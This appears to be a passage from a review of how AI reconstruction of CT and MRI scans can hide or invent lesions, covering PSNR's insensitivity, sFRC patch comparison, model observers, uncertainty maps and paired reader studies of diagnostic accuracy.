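When developers do have a full scan to compare with, an erased lesion shows up as pixels that differ from the reference. But developers commonly summarise the comparison in a single number for the whole image, which erasing a small lesion barely changes.

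The usual number is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the two images over all pixels. If $M$ is the largest possible pixel value, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

in decibels (dB), and a higher value is better. Now let a lesion take up a fraction $f$ of the volume. Outside the lesion the mean squared error is $\text{MSE}_{bg}$, and inside it is $r$ times as large. The average over the whole volume is

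$$\text{MSE} = f r\,\text{MSE}_{bg} + (1 - f)\,\text{MSE}_{bg} = \text{MSE}_{bg}\,[1 + f(r - 1)]$$

If the software had reproduced the lesion as well as everything else, $r$ would be 1 and the MSE would simply be $\text{MSE}_{bg}$. Subtracting one PSNR from the other cancels $M^2$ and $\text{MSE}_{bg}$, and leaves the formula that Mai and colleagues use:

$$|\Delta\text{PSNR}| = 10 \log_{10}\left(1 + f(r - 1)\right)$$

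A lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, might have a volume of 100 mm³. As a sphere it would be 5.8 mm across, large enough for a radiologist to see on a suitable scan. In a 1.4-litre brain (1,400,000 mm³), $f$ is about 0.0000714. If the typical error inside the infarct is ten times that outside, $r$ is 100, because the errors are squared. Then $f(r-1)$ is about 0.0071, and the PSNR falls by $10 \log_{10}(1.0071)$, or about 0.03 dB.

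Researchers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, and when an infarct disappears from the image, the score might only fall from 34.00 to 33.97. With the same $r$, losing a 500 mm³ infarct would lower the score by about 0.15 dB, and losing a 5 mm³ microbleed would lower it by less than 0.002 dB, which is too small to show after rounding. For the first infarct to lower the score by a full decibel, the typical error inside it would have to be about 60 times the error outside.

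This is a computed bound, not an observed error rate. Mai and colleagues chose $f$ and $r$ and assumed that the error is uniform outside the lesion. The calculation shows that software could erase an infarct without noticeably changing its score. It doesn't show whether any software has done so, or how often.

Delfino and colleagues note that developers also commonly train enhancement networks to optimise scores of this kind. When a network is trained purely on mean squared error, losing a small lesion adds almost nothing to the error, while smoothing noise across the rest of the image reduces it greatly. Squaring also discards the direction of the error, so making a bright lesion too dark counts the same as making healthy tissue too bright by the same amount. Some developers therefore give lesions extra weight during training, but they can do that only for lesions someone has already marked.

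### The simulated lesion at 8x

Processing can't restore information about the patient that the scanner didn't record. This is why the artificial brain lesion that FDA staff added to a scan, described earlier, vanished from both reconstructions at 8x. Both methods used the same measurements, which contained too little of the lesion for either to recover it.

So the AI did little to cause the loss of the lesion, but it hid that loss. The network had learned from images in the same public collection, and it filled the gap with plausible brain tissue, which the conventional method couldn't do because it had no learned anatomy.

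Delfino and colleagues expect a radiologist to distrust only the conventional image. This is plausible, but they base it on one example and didn't test it by showing the images to readers.

### What comparison with an unprocessed image can settle

As a safeguard, some of the manufacturers in the previous section keep the unprocessed image so that the AI image can be compared with it. But a denoiser that works properly changes nearly every pixel, so a change in one spot is not evidence of an error.

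Subtracting the enhanced image from the original helps only a little. Suppose noise makes each pixel vary by about 10 units, independently of its neighbours, and a denoiser removes a lesion 10 units brighter than its surroundings. A one-pixel lesion would look like any of the thousands of noise specks in the difference image, so a reader couldn't tell that the denoiser had removed a lesion. If the lesion covers 25 pixels, averaging over that area reduces the noise to about 2 units, and the 10-unit patch stands out. The comparison therefore works best for larger lesions, which readers are also less likely to need help with.

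Difference images are even harder to interpret with reconstruction software. The AI image contains filled-in detail that a conventional reconstruction of the same data lacks, so edges appear all over the difference image whether or not the detail is right. Even with a perfect original, simple subtraction couldn't establish whether the AI caused an error. In simulations by Bhadra and colleagues, one false structure appeared in the images from all three methods because of an error they had deliberately put into the measurements, not because of the learned prior. The difference between each image and the truth showed this structure as clearly as any hallucination.

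Comparing the two images can still settle some cases. If a lesion is obvious in the unprocessed image and missing from the AI image, the software has removed it. If a conventional reconstruction of the same data is unusable, the scan was too fast, and no detail in the AI image is very reliable. Findings that are faint, small or not measured by the scan are harder to check this way.

### Software that compares patch by patch

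Software might be able to sort the thousands of small differences that a person can't judge. Kc and colleagues, who also work at the FDA, developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) to do this. It compares an AI image with a full-quality reference one small square at a time, so the rest of the image can't hide a local error.

1. Cut the same small square from both images. For CT, they used squares of 64 by 64 pixels.
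2. Apply the Fourier transform to both squares and sort the result into rings by spatial frequency, from broad shapes in the centre to fine detail at the edge.
3. Calculate how well the two squares agree in each ring.
4. Find the frequency at which the agreement drops below a set level (0.5 for CT, 0.75 for MRI).
5. If the drop comes too early, at or below a second threshold, draw a red box around the square. Then move on to the next one.

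The agreement in a ring is a correlation:

$$\text{FRC} = \frac{\sum \hat{f}_1 \hat{f}_2^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum |\hat{f}_1|^2 \sum |\hat{f}_2|^2}}$$

Here $\hat{f}_1$ and $\hat{f}_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two squares, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the points in the ring. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

The second threshold matters most. Broad shapes nearly always agree, even if the AI has added something, while the finest detail never does, because noise makes it differ even between two full scans of the same object. Hallucinations tend to show up between these two levels of detail. Kc and colleagues set the threshold from examples. For CT, they used errors they had marked on images after consulting a medical officer, and for MRI, they used one of Bhadra's hallucination maps.

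They then ran sFRC on four brain images, which made 196 squares in all:

| Reconstruction | Acceleration | Squares flagged, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 2 |
| Conventional | 2x | 22 |
| Conventional | 3x | 60 |
| Neural network | 3x | 43 |
| Total variation (hand-written prior) | 3x | 42 |

The network repaired some of the damage from skipping data, but it fell far short of the full scan, and a hand-written rule did just as well. When the team reviewed the flagged squares with a medical officer, they found an anomaly in nearly all of them, such as thickened grey matter or a missing groove in the brain's surface. sFRC detects a mismatch with the reference, whatever the cause, so it also flagged "hallucinations" in conventional images, which are made without a learned prior.

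On CT, the team tested two super-resolution networks on 188 images. The newer network had better PSNR values than the older one on both versions of the test images. But sFRC flagged more squares in the newer network's output, 901 against 787 on the sharper version and 502 against 451 on the smoother. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flags could be false alarms. The older network mistakenly made a patch of fat as dark as air. Radiologists look for small amounts of air in the wrong place, so this error could have misled one.

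These numbers count the squares that sFRC flagged, not the share of all errors it caught, and it missed some. In one CT slice it missed errors that it flagged a few slices further on, and in the brain images both sFRC and Bhadra's map missed altered folds that were visible on inspection. All the CT test images came from one patient, whose scan had also supplied the examples for setting the threshold, so results on other patients could be worse.

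The choice of settings can determine whether sFRC flags anything. In a third test, on CT images made from only 36 X-ray views, it flagged nothing at one setting. With a stricter threshold and smaller squares, it flagged several regions, and the team confirmed errors there, including abnormal-looking bowel and missing muscle boundaries.

### Model observers

sFRC finds places where an image is wrong but not whether the error matters for a diagnosis. A model observer tests that directly. It is a program that performs a defined visual task on many images for which the right answer is known, and its score measures how much useful information the images contain.

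Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, tested how well a neural-network observer could tell a short line from a pair of dots. They inserted one of these into the white matter of synthetic brain images, simulated scans at full sampling and at 4.9x and 16.4x acceleration, and reconstructed the accelerated scans both conventionally and with AI. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the observer correctly tells which is which when given one image of each kind. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

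At 4.9x, the AI reconstruction raised the PSNR from 28.4 to 33.9 dB, a gain far larger than the 0.03 dB for a lost infarct. However, the observer's AUC was lower on the AI images than on a full scan, by about 25% when the line or the gap between the dots was 4 mm long and by about 5% at 5 mm. At 16.4x, the losses were about 40% and 10%.

The AI did help at 4.9x and the shortest lengths, where the observer did better on AI images than on conventional images made from the same data. This is consistent with the rule that processing can't add information about the patient, because cleaning up an image can make the information already in it easier to use. At 16.4x that advantage mostly disappeared, although the AI's PSNR was still far higher. In one example, the AI turned a line into what looked like two dots, and its image still had the better PSNR.

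Yu and colleagues tried to make their model observer resemble people, and checked it against four trained readers, who each judged 160 pairs of images for every combination of method and acceleration. The observer's scores matched the readers' within the 0.1 margin the team had set in advance. However, the readers weren't physicians, and they judged dots and lines rather than lesions. Kc and colleagues object more generally that a model observer tests one task at a time, while hallucinations are varied and hard to predict. For example, an observer designed to detect pairs of dots won't detect an extra loop of bowel.

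### Uncertainty maps

A map of where the AI image might be wrong, made from the patient's own scan, would be more useful to a radiologist. Uncertainty maps are an attempt at this. A common method, which doesn't require a reference image, generates many reconstructions that all fit the same measurements and calculates how much each pixel varies among them. The map is bright where the reconstructions differ, and the reader should be careful in those areas.

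This method is weak because all the reconstructions come from the same prior. In the two-pixel example, the patient has a bright spot (7, 3). If the network learned almost entirely from healthy people, 99 of 100 reconstructions might come out as (5, 5) and one as (7, 3). The standard deviation of the first pixel would then be only 0.2, a tenth of the 2 units by which the spot stood out. The map would therefore be dark, indicating low uncertainty, where the software erased the lesion.

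This can happen even when the network is well calibrated. If only one in 100 people with that measurement has the spot, a low uncertainty is correct on average but doesn't help the one person who has it.

Mai et al. and Iagaru et al. both warn that uncertainty maps can present errors as certain in this way. They base this warning on how the maps work, not on measurements of how often they fail. A map could still be useful for errors that vary between reconstructions, but a radiologist who treated the dark areas as checked would be misusing it.

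### Which of these could guide a reader in the clinic

| Aid | What it needs besides the AI image | Could it run on a patient's fast scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-consistency check | Raw data and a model of the scanner | Yes, but errors in the filled-in part don't affect it |
| Map of errors in the filled-in part | The true image and a model of the scanner | No |
| sFRC | A full-quality reference of the same anatomy | No |
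| Model observer | Many images with known answers | No |
| Uncertainty map | Usually raw data, and software that generates many reconstructions | Yes, but it can miss errors on which the reconstructions agree |
| Calculated limits on hallucinations | Raw data, a model of the scanner and a collection of realistic images | Possibly |

The aids that locate errors most reliably need a full scan, which the hospital skipped to save time. They are therefore tools for developers, regulators and perhaps medical physicists, who can arrange full scans for a test.

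Bhadra and colleagues found that hallucinated regions tended to recur in similar places from one brain to the next. If that holds for real products, a manufacturer could test its software on full scans and publish a list of the places where it most often goes wrong. Radiologists could then check those places more closely in every patient, without needing a full scan of each one.

Mai and colleagues note that commercial reconstruction software built into scanners doesn't export the raw data and coil information that calculations with $A$ require. A hospital therefore can't add an aid for checking a single patient's scan by itself, and the manufacturer would have to build it in. One fairly simple option would be to display the filled-in part separately, which doesn't require a true image. This would show how far a suspicious spot depends on the prior, though much of the real fine detail depends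 on it too.

When the aid marks a spot, a person still has to find out what is there. If two images fit the measurements equally well, analyzing those measurements further can't show which image is right. The radiologist needs new information, such as another sequence that shows the same spot, an earlier scan, or a repeat scan that collects more data.

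## Diagnosis from AI-processed and standard images compared: paired reader studies

An AI error matters most to a patient if it changes the diagnosis. Researchers check for such changes with paired reader studies, in which radiologists diagnose the same patients from both AI-processed and standard images.

Researchers shuffle the AI-processed and standard images and don't tell readers which version they are looking at. They usually wait a few weeks before showing a reader the same patient again, so she won't remember her first answer. Then they score each reading against a reference standard, ideally one that doesn't depend on either version, such as a biopsy. Because every patient appears in both versions, differences in how hard patients are to diagnose don't skew the comparison.

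The counts in this table are invented. They show what a paired study might find for 100 real lesions.

| Invented example | Found on AI image | Missed on AI image |
|---|---|---|
| Found on standard image | 80 | 12 |
| Missed on standard image | 3 | 5 |

The radiologists found 92 lesions on the standard images and 83 on the AI images. The 85 lesions that they found on both versions or missed on both don't show which version is better, so the usual test, McNemar's test, compares only the 12 found just on the standard images with the 3 found just on the AI images. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. This figure is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 5%.

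The loss of nine lesions is a net figure. If the readers had missed 12 lesions on the AI images that they found on the standard ones, and found 12 others only on the AI images, the study would have reported no difference. The software wouldn't necessarily be responsible for those 24 changes, because radiologists also miss things on a second look at the same image.

A paired study also doesn't measure whether readers catch the AI's errors. Each reader sees one version at a time, so if the software has erased a lesion, she is marked wrong for missing it and never knows that the software removed it. If the software has added a false structure and she dismisses it as an artifact, she has caught an error, but her score is the same as if the structure had never been there.

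### Liver metastases at a third of the dose

In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (Jensen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), the CT study mentioned in the second section, radiologists preferred the AI images but found fewer lesions on them. The team scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each had two scans in a single breath hold, one at the standard X-ray dose and one at a dose 65% lower. The team reconstructed the standard scan with conventional filtered back projection and the low-dose scan with AI. Three radiologists then looked for lesions. There were 161 (127 metastases and 34 benign), with an average size of 7 mm.

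| | Standard dose, conventional | Reduced dose, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average image quality score, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Lesions found, out of 161 | 159 (98.8%) | 136 (84.5%) |
| Lesions of 5 mm or less found, out of 65 | 63 (96.9%) | 47 (72.3%) |
| Lesions classified correctly, out of 161 | 129 (80.1%) | 108 (67.1%) |

The quality scores and the totals for all lesions come from the account by Delfino and colleagues. The metastases also stood out better from the noise on the AI images, so those images would have scored higher on a computed quality measure even though radiologists missed more on them.

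The readers reported less confidence in their findings on the reduced-dose scans, even though they liked those images better. But doubts about visible lesions don't help a radiologist find lesions she can't see.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that the AI scans preserved detection of lesions larger than 5 mm. Subtracting the small lesions from the totals leaves 96 larger ones. Readers found all 96 on the standard scans and 89 on the AI scans. That loss is much smaller than the one for small lesions, but "preserved" overstates the result.

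### Was it the dose or the AI?

The study changed two things at once, so it can't show which of them made the readers miss those lesions. The dose is an obvious possible cause. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, had already found that even a modest cut in dose made liver metastases harder to evaluate, and that iterative reconstruction, a conventional way to reduce noise, couldn't make up for it.

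Separating the effect of dose from that of the reconstruction method requires both kinds of reconstruction at every dose. A Norwegian study, *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad and colleagues, 2025), did this by scanning 44 patients at three doses and reconstructing every scan with both a conventional iterative method and a strong setting of an AI method. Two radiologists searched the images for lesions. A third determined which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scans and all of each patient's earlier and later imaging. The table counts a lesion as found if either of the two readers marked it.

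| Average dose | Conventional: lesions found, out of 348 | AI: lesions found, out of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (14.2 mGy) | 289 (83.0%) | 289 (83.0%) |
| Medium (7.8 mGy) | 222 (63.8%) | 227 (65.2%) |
| Low (5.1 mGy) | 201 (57.8%) | 205 (58.9%) |

At any given dose, readers found almost the same number of lesions with either reconstruction method, but with both methods they missed dozens more when the dose was lowered. The AI reduced noise by 40% on average but didn't help readers find the lesions they missed at lower doses. For lesions of 10 mm or less, detection fell from 79% on standard-dose conventional images to 55% on medium-dose AI images and 45% on low-dose ones. The low-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the contrast agent had begun to fade from the liver. This may account for a little of the drop, but it can't have affected the comparison between the two methods at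 the same dose.

This makes it likely that the dose caused most of the loss in the 2022 study, though the two studies differ in several ways. For example, the "reduced" dose in the 2022 study, 12.2 mGy, was close to the Norwegian hospital's standard dose, and the AI was at a weaker setting. Even if the dose caused the loss, the AI still contributes to the harm because it makes a low-dose scan look good enough to use, and a hospital that buys the software to cut the dose will use the two together.

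The readers may have found partly different lesions each time, so the matching totals of 289 don't rule out that the AI made some lesions harder to find. They correctly classified 17 of the 51 benign lesions on the conventional standard-dose images but only 9 on the AI ones. The gap was much smaller at the lower doses, so the standard-dose difference could be due to chance.

Other CT studies have found that AI helps. Njølstad and colleagues cite one by Caruso and colleagues, whose readers found 32 of 33 tiny liver lesions with AI reconstruction and 26 with conventional reconstruction at the same standard dose, though they also cite one by Cao and colleagues that found no difference for 25 small lesions. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* also reports a benefit, using scans that a hospital reconstructed once conventionally and three times with AI. But the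 study included only patients whose radiology report already described a liver metastasis. This excluded patients with healthy livers, in whom AI could have produced false alarms, and patients whose only metastasis the original radiologist had overlooked.

### Prostate MRI at three and six times the speed

Van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, tested acceleration with eight radiologists who averaged 12 years' experience with prostate MRI. They used scans of 120 patients in Groningen, the Netherlands, 25 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The AI network was trained on scans made in New York.

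The standard version of the main anatomical sequence, T2-weighted, took about three to nine minutes because the scanner measured everything three times and averaged the results. For the 3x version, the researchers kept only one of the three measurements. For the 6x version, they also discarded half of that measurement's k-space lines, which simulates a scan of 33 to 87 seconds. Each radiologist had three reading sessions four weeks apart, with all three versions mixed in each session.

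The reader rated her suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100, first from the T2-weighted images alone and then with diffusion images, which show how freely water moves in the tissue. The researchers didn't accelerate the diffusion images. AUC here is the chance that a reader gives a patient with cancer a higher score than a patient without it.

| | Standard | 3x with AI | 6x with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
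| AUC, T2-weighted images only | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, with diffusion images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity, T2-weighted images only | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Specificity, T2-weighted images only | 49% | 51% | 47% |
| Overall image quality, out of 4 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The AUC fell with each step in acceleration, although readers rated the faster images at least as highly. The fall on T2-weighted images wasn't significant (p = 0.08). Most of the gap disappeared when readers also had the diffusion images (p = 0.64), presumably because a radiologist who can't see a tumour well on one sequence may still see it on another. This is reassuring for hospitals that accelerate only one sequence, but it provides little evidence about accelerating both.

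The researchers also found that radiologists tended to agree with each other less on the 6x T2-weighted images than on the standard ones. The drop was small in two of the three groups of readers and large in the third, so an average across all eight readers may hide a greater loss for some.

The study's result is uncertain for several reasons. Only 25 patients had significant cancer, so each one accounts for four percentage points of sensitivity. The accelerated scans were simulated, so the study could not capture one benefit of a real short scan, which is that the patient has less time to move. Of the 95 patients counted as not having significant cancer, 71 had no biopsy and were classed as negative because the radiologist who originally read the full scan saw nothing suspicious. If that radiologist missed a tumour, a reader who correctly spotted it on an AI image would be marked wrong.

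### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equivalent

A p-value of 0.08 means that if acceleration made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance 8% of the time. It doesn't mean that acceleration makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For the 6x images, that range runs from a slight improvement (a gain in AUC of 0.05) to a serious deterioration (a loss of 0.12). The researchers' estimates of the loss, 0.02 at 3x and 0.04 at 6x, are a little smaller than the gaps between the averages in the table.

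A small study can easily produce a result of "no significant difference". In the invented example at the start of this section, the readers lost 12 lesions and gained 3, and the p-value was 3.5%. In a study a third of the size with the same proportions, they would lose 4 and gain 1. They would still find about 10% fewer lesions on the AI images, but the p-value would be about 38%, so the researchers would report no significant difference.

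To show that AI images are as good as standard ones, researchers have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. If the prostate researchers had set a margin of 0.05, the 6x images would have failed this test, since the interval reaches 0.12. The study would not have proved them worse either, because it was too small to settle the question.

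Radiologists often disagree about the same image. Interchangeability studies, which researchers have used for accelerated knee MRI, test whether replacing one radiologist's standard images with AI images increases this disagreement. Suppose two radiologists agree about the meniscus in 85% of patients when both read standard knee scans, and in 83% when one reads the AI version. The switch then adds two percentage points of disagreement. If the confidence interval around that figure stays below a margin set in advance, the researchers call the versions interchangeable.

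Agreement between radiologists is a sensible test of whether a hospital can switch to AI-processed images without disrupting its reports, and it doesn't require surgery or a biopsy on every patient. But two radiologists can agree and both be wrong, for example by missing the same tear. The more they already disagree, the more easily an occasional AI error can go unnoticed among their ordinary differences.

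### Does super-resolution create false positives?

Super-resolution software adds apparent detail that the scanner didn't measure, so it might produce false lesions. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, tested it on microbleeds, tiny deposits left by bleeding in the brain. They reconstructed brain scans of 69 patients with ordinary AI and with AI that included super-resolution. Three readers searched both versions for microbleeds, at least two weeks apart. The reference was a separate, more sensitive sequence from the same patients, on which two other readers identified 46 microbleeds, 30 of them smaller than 2.5 mm.

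*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* made the same comparison for brain metastases. Each pair of numbers in the table lists ordinary AI first and super-resolution second. The readers in one study don't correspond to those in the other.

| Reader | Microbleeds found | False positives | Metastases found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
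| 1 | 48%, 52% | 45, 39 | 81%, 79% | 95, 72 |
| 2 | 41%, 46% | 23, 18 | 87%, 92% | 166, 133 |
| 3 | 41%, 43% | 20, 9 | 65%, 69% | 71, 39 |

All the readers in both studies made fewer false-positive marks with super-resolution. Most also found slightly more lesions, though none of those differences was significant. In both studies, readers did significantly better with super-resolution on a combined score that credits them for real lesions and penalises them for false ones.

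These comparisons are reasonable evidence that adding super-resolution to AI reconstruction doesn't greatly increase the number of false lesions radiologists report. They can't show that AI images are safer than conventional ones, because neither comparison included conventional images. A false positive is any mark a reader made where the reference showed no lesion, so some may have been real blood vessels mistaken for lesions. We can't tell from the studies how many of the marks were on false structures created by the software.

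The results depended more on the reader than on the software. On the same super-resolution images, the first microbleed reader marked 39 false lesions and the third marked 9. Most readers missed at least half of the microbleeds on both versions of the images. Asari and colleagues suggest this may be because the reference sequence defined which microbleeds counted as real.

The results of the metastasis study also depend on whether researchers count metastases or patients. The first reader found slightly fewer metastases with super-resolution, but she identified every patient who had any, as she had done without it. The two versions were therefore equally sensitive when she was deciding whether cancer had reached the brain, but the missed metastases would matter for radiotherapy aimed at each one.

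### When the scanner really does run faster

Some researchers run the fast sequence on patients instead of simulating it. In *Ultrafast Brain MRI at 3 T for MS*, 17 people with multiple sclerosis were scanned with both a 51-second AI-enhanced brain sequence and longer conventional ones. Readers detected the patients' 568 lesions about equally well on the ultrafast images and on a conventional 3D sequence reformatted into the same plane.

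Lesions in one brain share the same scan, the same head movement and often the same kind of disease, so the count of 568 lesions makes the study look larger than it is. For rare failures, the number of patients matters more. If the software failed badly in one patient in 20, a sample of 17 patients would have a 42% chance of including no one affected.

*Ultra-Fast Sub-Minute Brain MRI with Deep-Learning-reconstruction for Anesthesia-Free Emergency Imaging in Children* evaluated 36 scans of young children, who often need a general anaesthetic to keep still in an MRI scanner. The sequences took 47 seconds in total. Four readers reported at least acceptable diagnostic confidence for 94% of the scans and felt able to rule out acute problems, though this doesn't prove that they were right. The fast images can still be worthwhile even if they are worse than a full-length MRI, because the realistic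 alternative for a frightened toddler may be an anaesthetic, a delay or a CT scan with its radiation.

For prostate cancer, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* describes a study of 77 men by Oerther and colleagues. A three-and-a-half-minute protocol that used AI performed about as well as a standard one of nearly 26 minutes. The short protocol also left out some sequences, including those with contrast agent, so the result applies to the whole protocol and not to the AI alone. In a study by Bischoff and colleagues, AI reconstruction changed the score on the usual scale of suspicion for prostate cancer in 6% of patients. A changed score may be a correction or a new mistake, and only a reference standard can show which.

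The same review covers 33 studies of AI-reconstructed prostate MRI. Those on T2-weighted imaging had a median of 46 participants. Only one of the 33 gave enough detail to calculate the size of any effect on diagnosis, so the reviewers couldn't combine the results. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) describes the evidence on diagnostic accuracy for CT as limited and often restricted to a single hospital or manufacturer.

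### How good the reader studies are

Mai and colleagues, who calculated how little an erased infarct changes the PSNR, also reviewed how researchers evaluate accelerated brain MRI. They searched seven databases in July 2026 and included 263 studies. Only 57 of these had people assess the images, while the other 206 tested algorithms without human readers.

Only 18 of the 263 papers recorded both a computed quality score and a reader's assessment of the same data. Developers rely on such scores because they are quick and cheap, but they need to measure both to find out whether a score reflects what radiologists see. The reviewers classified the papers mainly from titles and abstracts, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

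The share of studies with a reader assessment fell from 32% to 18% as the field grew, and has since risen only to 21%. Generative networks, which can produce new, plausible tissue, are among the least tested, with a reader assessment in 11% of the studies that used them. The review also found no named public dataset that covers acute stroke or bleeding in the brain, where a missed lesion can be an emergency.

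The reviewers then rated the 57 reader studies for risk of bias, using a standard checklist called QUADAS-2.

| Part of the study | Low risk | Unclear | High risk | Typical reason for a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of patients | 15 | 19 | 23 | Researchers hand-picked patients or included unusually many with disease |
| Reading of the AI images | 26 | 9 | 22 | Readers could see the reference, or researchers used it to choose settings |
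| Reference standard | 26 | 15 | 16 | The comparison images themselves defined which lesions were real |
| Flow and timing | 45 | 7 | 5 | Not given |

A reader who can see the full scan while she scores the AI image already knows where the lesion is. She easily spots a faint smudge that she would have missed in the clinic, and credits the AI image with showing it. The prostate review found one study with this problem, in which readers compared the two versions side by side and knew which was which. The reviewers warn that such readers may favour the technique they expect to be better.

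Using the standard images as the ground truth tends to bias a study against AI. If a reader reports a real lesion that appears only on the AI image, it is counted as a false positive. The biases in these studies therefore don't all favour AI, and no simple correction would remove them.

The ratings are approximate. The three reviewers rated the studies independently, and their agreement was only fair on the 18 they had set aside as harder to judge. They also note that most reader studies measure whether readers agree with each other, which doesn't show whether any of them is right.

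### Errors too rare for a small study

Suppose 100 patients have an AI-processed scan, and a study finds no serious AI errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the software makes a serious error in a fraction $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is $(1-p)^{100}$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

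So a perfect result is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a hospital that scans 10,000 patients a year would have about 300 serious errors annually. When a study finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of patients gives roughly the highest error rate compatible with that result. This limit is about 6.5% for 46 patients, the median in the prostate review. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients without an error.

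This assumes that someone would have recognised every error. If readers notice only 30% of errors, as in the invented example in the first section, then seeing no errors in 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

Few research groups can get radiologists to read thousands of scans twice. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) used cancer-detection software instead, testing it on simulated 4x and 8x scans from 306 patients. AI reconstruction made the 4x images look much more like the originals than a conventional reconstruction did, but the software detected cancer no better on them than on the conventional ones. Its AUC for identifying patients with probable cancer fell from 0.87 on the full scans to 0.78 on the AI-reconstructed 4x scans. The software still found the same share of cancers, but its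 specificity dropped from 75% to 54%, so it raised many more false alarms.

The software was trained only on full scans, and the reconstruction network was simpler than the one in the team's 2026 study, so radiologists reading images from a current product might do better. To check whether the software's results matched a person's judgement, the researchers chose the 15 patients whose results had changed the most between the full and accelerated scans and the 15 whose results had changed the least. An experienced radiologist viewed each patient's full and accelerated images together and judged whether they were consistent. Agreement between the radiologist and the software was 0.2 for the 4x images and 0.4 for the 8x images, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

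## Can readers tell that an image has been altered? Recognition experiments

In some experiments, researchers ask readers, in various ways, whether the image itself looks wrong, a question they don't ask radiologists in paired reader studies. In most of these experiments, readers try to tell AI-processed scans from conventional ones, or fake images from real ones. In one early competition, readers judged AI reconstructions with the full scan in front of them.

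### Six radiologists with the full scan in view

In 2020, researchers at Facebook and New York University ran a competition for software that reconstructs brain MRI from incomplete data. They discarded three quarters of the data from full scans in one track and seven eighths in another, and gave entrants the rest. The third track, Transfer, used scans from GE and Philips machines, although entrants had trained their networks only on Siemens scans.

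*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that three teams in each track became finalists based on a computed similarity score. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years' experience then ranked the finalists' images of six brain scans per track by how well each showed the abnormality. They didn't know which team had made which image, but they had the full scan as a reference.

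The radiologists noticed hallucinations. In one 4x image, the network had created a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An 8x image contained a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some networks had made an abnormality look like a normal vessel or a groove in the brain's surface. These images had high similarity scores, but the hallucinations lowered the radiologists' opinion of them. Several radiologists said none of the 8x or Transfer images would be acceptable. At 4x, several saw no important difference between the finalists on some scans.

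This shows that experienced readers can spot such errors when they have a good original. We can't tell how often they do, because Muckley and colleagues don't report how many hallucinations the images contained or how many each radiologist noticed.

They do report how far the radiologists agreed, using Kendall's W. If $m$ readers each rank $n$ images, then

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each image's rank total and the average rank total. For example, four of the six radiologists might rank three images in the order A, B, C, a fifth in the order A, C, B, and the last in the order B, C, A. The totals would be 8, 12 and 16, so $S$ would be 32 and $W$ would be 384/864, or 0.44. Perfect agreement would give a $W$ of 1, and six people ranking at random would average about 0.17.

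The real values of W were 0.457 at 4x and 0.386 at 8x, so agreement was about as loose as in the example. Most of the disagreement concerned two finalists with almost identical similarity scores and may have had little to do with hallucinations. On the Transfer track, where the finalists differed more clearly, W was 0.781.

### Telling AI reconstruction from conventional

Without a full scan for comparison, a radiologist may have only the image itself to tell her whether AI was involved.

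In *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes*, Pula, Korbecki and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can see that an image has been altered. They reconstructed head CT scans of 50 patients with suspected stroke twice, once with a conventional iterative method and once with GE's AI method at its strongest setting. Four readers with 5 to 10 years' experience in neuroradiology assessed all 100 versions in random order.

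The readers correctly identified 77% of the AI-processed images and 67% of the conventional ones. Overall, they were right 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual readers ranged from 57% to 81%, and the more experienced ones weren't consistently better. A weaker AI setting would probably be harder to recognise, since it changes the image less.

These figures measure how well readers recognized AI processing, not how well they found errors, since Pula and colleagues planted no errors and didn't ask readers to find any. In a hospital that runs the AI on every head CT, a reader could answer "AI" every time and be right, and she could learn the same thing more reliably from a written label.

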